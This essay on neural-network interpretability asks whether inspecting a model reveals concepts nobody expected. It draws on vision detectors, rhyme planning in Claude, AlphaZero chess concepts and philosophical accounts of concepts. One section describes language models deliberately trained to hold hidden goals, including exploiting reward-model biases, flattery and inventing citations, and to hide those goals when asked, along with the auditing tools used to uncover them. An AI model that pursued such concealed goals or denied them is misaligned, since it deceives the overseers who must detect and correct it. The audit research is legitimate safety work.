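Freiesleben sets two requirements for part of a model to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it must remove or change the concept's effect on the model's predictions. A part that represents addition, for instance, should be active whenever the network adds, and without it the network should fail at sums it could do before. He criticises interpretability research for relying too often on activity alone.

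Experiments on other neurons support Freiesleben. After *Network Dissection*, members of the same group removed single neurons and measured the effect. By Freiesleben's summary, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the categories concerned fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. He takes this as evidence against the idea that single neurons represent concepts. It could also mean that several neurons represent a concept together, so losing one matters little. Removing the whole family of high-low frequency detectors would therefore be a fairer test than removing one. By Freiesleben's standard, the claim that they represent frequency contrast is still only half established.

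Knowledge is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about how much it requires. Räz uses a deliberately modest account, in which having a concept requires certain abilities but not consciousness. He distinguishes a concept's extension (everything it applies to) from its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. Someone who grasps the meaning of "cat" can infer that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. The extension of frequency contrast would be all the image patches where fine texture meets coarse texture, and part of its meaning would be that such a change often marks the edge of an object. The connections from the detectors to the boundary detectors resemble this inference, so on Räz's account the network may have a small part of the concept.

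According to Freiesleben, another philosopher, Florian Boge, holds that networks develop only "functional concept proxies", which function as concepts in certain contexts but do not capture a concept's meaning or its relations to other concepts. A person who sees a watermark understands that the change in texture does not mark the edge of an object. It is unknown whether anything later in InceptionV1 makes this distinction. If nothing does, "proxy" would be a more accurate word than "concept".

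Neither philosopher's account makes the detectors an example of a network knowing something in the ordinary sense, as a person knows that backgrounds are often out of focus. The discovery supports the simpler claim that inspection revealed something the network had learned to detect. If removing the detectors had the predicted effect, that would support the further claim that the network relies on them.

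### Whether a network can teach people a new concept

Champion's article helps identify what kind of novelty the detectors represent. She uses "surprise" narrowly, to mean a change in how useful people think an idea is. In one of her examples, a program designed experiments in quantum optics. Physicists believed that two crystals, each producing three-dimensional entanglement between photons, could give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. The program found a design that gave ten, which contradicted a definite expectation that physicists had a reason to hold.

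Nobody had argued that a network could not contain high-low frequency detectors, and as far as the published record shows, the team had never considered them. Champion calls this unawareness of a true proposition deep ignorance. A person in that state neither believes the proposition, disbelieves it nor suspends judgement about it. In her terms, the discovery ended the team's deep ignorance but did not surprise them. Ending deep ignorance can still be valuable, because it gives researchers something new to investigate. But a team can be deeply ignorant of something that another field has known for decades.

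She also describes a study that separated what an algorithm had found from what people already knew. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) trained a program to predict whether judges would detain defendants before trial, using photographs of the defendants among other data. To find out what the program had learned, they altered synthetic faces to raise or lower its prediction and asked people to describe the difference. They chose non-experts so that expert knowledge would not add to what the program had learned. The descriptions included "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". They also found that factors known from earlier research explained only a modest part of the program's success.

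Researchers could run a similar check on the detectors by fitting a filter-rectify-filter model from vision science to the responses of mixed3a 136 on a large set of photographs. If the model predicted the responses almost perfectly, vision scientists would already have described everything the neuron does. Any substantial part of the responses that the model failed to predict would be the place to look for something new.

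Some philosophers doubt that machine learning can change scientific concepts, because people build their existing concepts into the system. Champion attributes a version of this view to Emanuele Ratti, who argues that biologists must use existing concepts to label the training data or interpret the results. She replies that labels need not prevent conceptual change, since identifying something is not the same as understanding it. The detectors support her reply, because the network did not take the feature from the labels people supplied for ImageNet.

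The survey also fits what Champion calls learning independent of local theory, theory that defines or explains the particular thing under study. The team had general ideas about vision, such as that neurons form families whose members differ in orientation, but apparently had no theory about frequency contrast. Champion compares such work to experiments that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once without a hypothesis about any of them.

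The case is less encouraging about interpretation. Boge argues that a network may discover a pattern that nobody can understand. Champion reports his view that, in the most exploratory research, understanding would require people who happen to have the necessary "exotic" ideas. The Clarity team didn't need exotic ideas, because spatial frequency is a standard concept in both neuroscience and image processing, and the team only had to combine it with the idea of an edge. The detectors therefore show that people can recognise an unfamiliar combination of familiar concepts, but not what would happen if a network had learned something for which people had no concepts to combine.

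Freiesleben's definition of a human concept makes it harder to find a clearer example. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A feature meets this definition as soon as researchers can explain it to their readers, so no published explanation can contain a concept that is still beyond people. A stronger case would be a feature that people learned to use only after studying a network, and that specialists in the relevant field confirmed they had lacked before. The high-low frequency detectors do not meet that standard, because vision scientists had been showing people fine and coarse stripes on two sides of a border since at least 1986.

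## Later tests of whether inspection finds the unexpected

The Clarity team found the high-low frequency detectors during a survey, so nobody had decided beforehand what would count as success or failure. Later studies of other networks come closer to testing whether inspection finds the unexpected. In one, researchers started with a definite expectation, and what they found in the network contradicted it. In another, researchers hid behaviours in networks for an investigator to find, so they could count both the behaviours found and those missed. In a third, researchers extracted ideas from a chess program and tested with grandmasters whether people could learn them.

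### A language model that prepares its rhymes

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that its researchers had guessed that a model writing a rhyming couplet would compose most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and look for a suitable word only at the end.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, including Chris Olah, tested the guess on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They first trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, with 30 million features replacing its neurons. This stand-in is closely related to a sparse autoencoder. A program then traced which features had contributed to a given word.

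The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important features were already active at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" excited features for words with that ending, which in turn excited features for "rabbit" and "habit". If the model had improvised, features for rhyme and meaning would have come together only at the last word.

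This trace describes the stand-in, which reproduces Claude only approximately, so the researchers also intervened in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the rhyme feature instead produced "jaguar", which fits the line about hunger but doesn't rhyme. The researchers also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

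The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped to produce "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them changed the line's structure. In a random sample of 25 poems, the team injected features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, because one of the displayed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare".

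The test could have contradicted the planning account, since suppressing the features might have had no effect or might have changed only the last word of the line.

The rhyme study also contradicted something the researchers had believed, so it was a surprise in Champion's narrow sense. Other people would have been less surprised, since Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of planning in language models and in networks that play games. The researchers had also considered planning a possibility before they looked, so inspection helped them choose between two answers they already had. The Clarity team, by contrast, apparently had not thought of frequency contrast until they examined the neurons.

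Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the stand-in lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan. By their own rough estimate, the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The estimate includes both expected and unexpected insights, but it gives readers some idea of how many attempts lie behind each published case.

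### Checking the result with simpler tools

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object in *What's the plan?* that the evidence for planning consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, Claude, and that outsiders cannot reproduce it because they cannot inspect the model's weights. They looked for planning in 23 models with public weights, ranging from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, without training a substitute model.

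Their method starts with lists of first lines that have different rhymes. For each rhyme, they average the model's internal activity at a chosen position, usually the last word of the line. To push the model from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain", they compute

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}})$$

where each $\bar{x}$ is an average over 85 lines, and add $s$ to the activity at that one position. The model then writes the second line normally. In most of the models, this produced the new rhyme about as often as the model managed the original rhyme without interference.

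That result alone would not prove planning, because changing the activity at "sick" might only change the sound that the model later has to match, and the model could still improvise the match at the end of the next line. Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to finish what was left. After a first line ending in "brick", for example, one model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If it still completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" when the line ending in "brick" is gone, the remaining words must make that ending likely.

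In all 23 models, the intended rhyme returned more often than chance. Lines written with $s$ applied produced the new rhyme again at similar rates, so the intervention had changed the words leading up to the last word as well as the last word itself. The team found a similar effect in answers to questions. When it steered a model from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", the model also switched more often from "an" to "a" before the answer.

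The replication supports the general claim that models plan more than it supports the details of the Claude result. Intervening at the last word of the first line worked in every model. But intervening at the line break, the position that matters in Claude, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, two of Google's open models, so not every model stores its rhyme there.

Simpler tools confirmed the effect just as well, and on far more models, but this doesn't show that they would have found it first. Maar and colleagues already knew from Lindsey and colleagues what to look for and where.

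### Behaviours hidden for an investigator to find

Neither study measures how much inspection misses, because nobody knows everything a trained model contains. One solution is to plant something in a model deliberately and test whether inspection finds it. In 2025, Anthropic had teams search for a goal that researchers had trained into a version of Claude. The goal was to exploit biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The altered Claude tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the company's interpretability methods found features related to it.

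A test on one altered model cannot show which methods work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 altered models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations or opposing AI regulation. For each behaviour, they made four models by combining two ways of instilling it with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

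The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working as an automated agent. It was told that there was a hidden behaviour to find, but not which one. It questioned the altered model, used whatever extra tool the experiment allowed, and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if a separate classifier judged that at least one of the ten guesses described the hidden behaviour. The team ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, for a total of 896 per tool.

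| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat only) | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

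With ten guesses, an agent that just listed common worries about language models would sometimes be right, so the differences between the tools are more informative than the totals. The three best tools don't need access to the model's internal activity. In each, another language model writes a varied set of inputs and returns all the results together. When the agent had to write such inputs itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

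The Petri result resembles a problem with Network Dissection, which could only return concepts from its fixed list. Petri generated its conversations from 106 prepared instructions, many of them about sabotage in high-stakes situations. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 without the transcripts, apparently because the prepared instructions drew attention away from that behaviour.

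The five tools that read the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. They helped little with models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the audit. The agent sometimes neglected the tool, missed the relevant parts of its output, or saw relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. A patient person might do better with the same output, since the agent stopped after writing 25,000 tokens.

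Hidden behaviours of this kind are easier to find if the model's output describes them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports audits of models with planted clinical biases. The more readily a model verbalised its bias, the more often an auditor without internal access found it (correlation 0.79). InceptionV1 does not produce text, so the tools that did best in AuditBench have no direct equivalent for it. The closest substitute is to run it on a wide variety of images.

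Planting a behaviour makes it possible to count failures, but the designers had to think of all 14 behaviours first. The agent's success rate therefore measures how well it finds something it was not told about, and is only weak evidence of how well it would find features nobody had imagined.

### Sparse autoencoders as a way to find unknowns

AuditBench is relevant to a wider dispute about sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have mostly tested sparse autoencoders on the wrong tasks. They think the method may be good for discovering which concepts matter, but a poor choice for working with a concept someone has already named.

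A 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues compared simple classifiers on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a language model's ordinary activity did at least as well as those that used the features of a sparse autoencoder, even when examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, or when one answer was much more common than the other.

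Wu and colleagues, also in 2025, tested methods for detecting 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the sparse autoencoder, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. They also tried to make a model mention a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Raising the matching feature's activity worked less well than training the model on suitable examples or asking it in the prompt. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

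Peng and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the detection failures. A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the model's activity, so the features cannot contain information that the activity lacks, and they usually lose some. When someone already knows the concept and has labelled examples, it makes sense to use the original activity. But a classifier trained to recognise basketball players cannot be used to discover what else the network distinguishes.

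The position paper's main positive example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. Nobody specified the concepts beforehand. The hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, common phrases or prompting a language model, and raters found them more helpful. Movva is also a joint first author of the position paper, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

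A wrong description does less damage in this kind of work than in detection. If the autoencoder suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, researchers can test this without the autoencoder by labeling for themselves which headlines are about protests. The striped images also provided an independent test of the high-low frequency detectors.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have specified it as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar, as spatial frequency was to the Clarity team. This is a lower standard than requiring new knowledge, so their position is easier to defend.

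They also list auditing as a promising use, but later evidence from AuditBench counts against this. The agent had to discover a hidden behaviour it did not know in advance, and sparse autoencoders hardly helped. One possible explanation is that the team extracted features from 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in particular situations. Another is that the agent made poor use of what it received.

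Unlike the audits, the headline study also had a measured outcome for every headline, which a program could use to pick a few relevant features from thousands. An auditor who does not know what is wrong with a model has no such data, and the survey of InceptionV1 had none either. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be most useful for discovery when researchers know what they want to explain but are still looking for the explanation.

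Peng and colleagues count the rhyme study as another success for the method, and Lindsey and colleagues did find the planned words with features of this kind. But simpler interventions also reveal planning. The study therefore shows that such features can help researchers decide where to look, but it is weak evidence that no other method would have helped.

### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

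The previous examples all ended with something people could easily understand. Researchers can use chess to look for knowledge that experts lack, because programs play better than any person and stronger play is easy to recognise. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for concepts that people already use and found many. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people don't already use.

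When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores a tree of possible continuations. The team compared the line of play it preferred with lines it judged worse. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ its activity at the same step of a worse one. A program then searched for a list of numbers $v$ such that

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^- \qquad \text{for every step } t$$

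The product $v \cdot z$ multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in $v$ and adds up the results. It measures how strongly a candidate concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the better line. The program favoured solutions that use few neurons. If a plan seemed to avoid something, the team reversed the inequality.

Many such lists would be meaningless, so the researchers filtered them in two ways before involving any person. They first tested whether a candidate was teachable by finding positions that exemplified it, training another network on them, and checking whether that network improved faster at similar positions. A random $v$ should produce no such improvement.

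The second filter was for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network, and compared the rank of the resulting activity, which is the number of independent directions in a set of patterns. The patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), for example, have rank 2 because the third is the sum of the other two. In two late layers, the activity from AlphaZero's games had a higher rank than the activity from human games, although the positions themselves had a lower rank. The team kept concepts that relied on directions particular to AlphaZero's games.

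This filter is useful but indirect. A direction may be missing from a sample of grandmaster games because people don't understand the idea, or because positions that require it seldom arise in their games. Four top grandmasters took a more direct test. They first tried to find the best moves in positions that required a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to other examples, and finally tried new positions. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first ones.

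In one example, White has a natural attack on the black king, and most players would continue with a rook capture. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

Neither the researchers nor the grandmasters knew the concepts in advance, and the study would have failed if the second network had not learned from the examples or the grandmasters had not improved. It is therefore stronger evidence than the high-low frequency detectors that people can learn an idea from a network. But the study had only four players and compared each one with their own earlier performance. They may have improved partly because they had practised, or because they had learned in a general way to expect unusual moves from AlphaZero.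 A control group could study equally strong AlphaZero moves that share no concept. If that group improved as much, extracting concepts would have added little to what players already gain from studying AlphaZero's games.

The method also partly addresses the worry that researchers overlook features they would not recognise. A program selected the concepts and people learned them from examples, so Schut and colleagues did not have to recognise a concept to select it. The method can still miss concepts, because its filter discards anything another network cannot learn from examples. According to the study, the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles, so many of them, like an edge in spatial frequency, are combinations of ideas people already had.

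### How the 2021 study would have fared

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert and colleagues did not run a blind test, but the feature would probably have passed a simple one. Researchers could mix the neurons' images and connections with material from other neurons, then ask people who had never heard of the feature to describe each neuron. The contrast in the optimised images is plain enough that many people should notice it.

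They also never attempted an intervention like the one in the rhyme study. The equivalent would be to activate the detectors artificially where the texture does not change and see whether the network responds as if there were a boundary. Judging by the weights, boundary detectors in mixed3b would probably respond.

The survey left open how many unexpected features it missed, and a test like AuditBench would address that question. One group could plant unusual detectors in copies of an image classifier, and another could survey the copies without knowing what they contained. The Clarity team's handwritten curve detectors show that people can build such neurons by setting weights. Planted neurons might be easier to spot than trained ones, in which case the test would overestimate the share of unexpected features that a survey finds.

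A comparison with simpler methods would have partly favored those methods, because Entezari and Bair had found similar units without inspecting every neuron. However, they had to think of blur first, which wasn't necessary in the survey.

The chess study's test is the hardest, and high-low frequency detectors would have passed only part of it. Another network might well learn to recognise objects faster if it started with these detectors, though nobody has tried this. They would have failed the novelty requirement, because vision scientists already knew about the cue.
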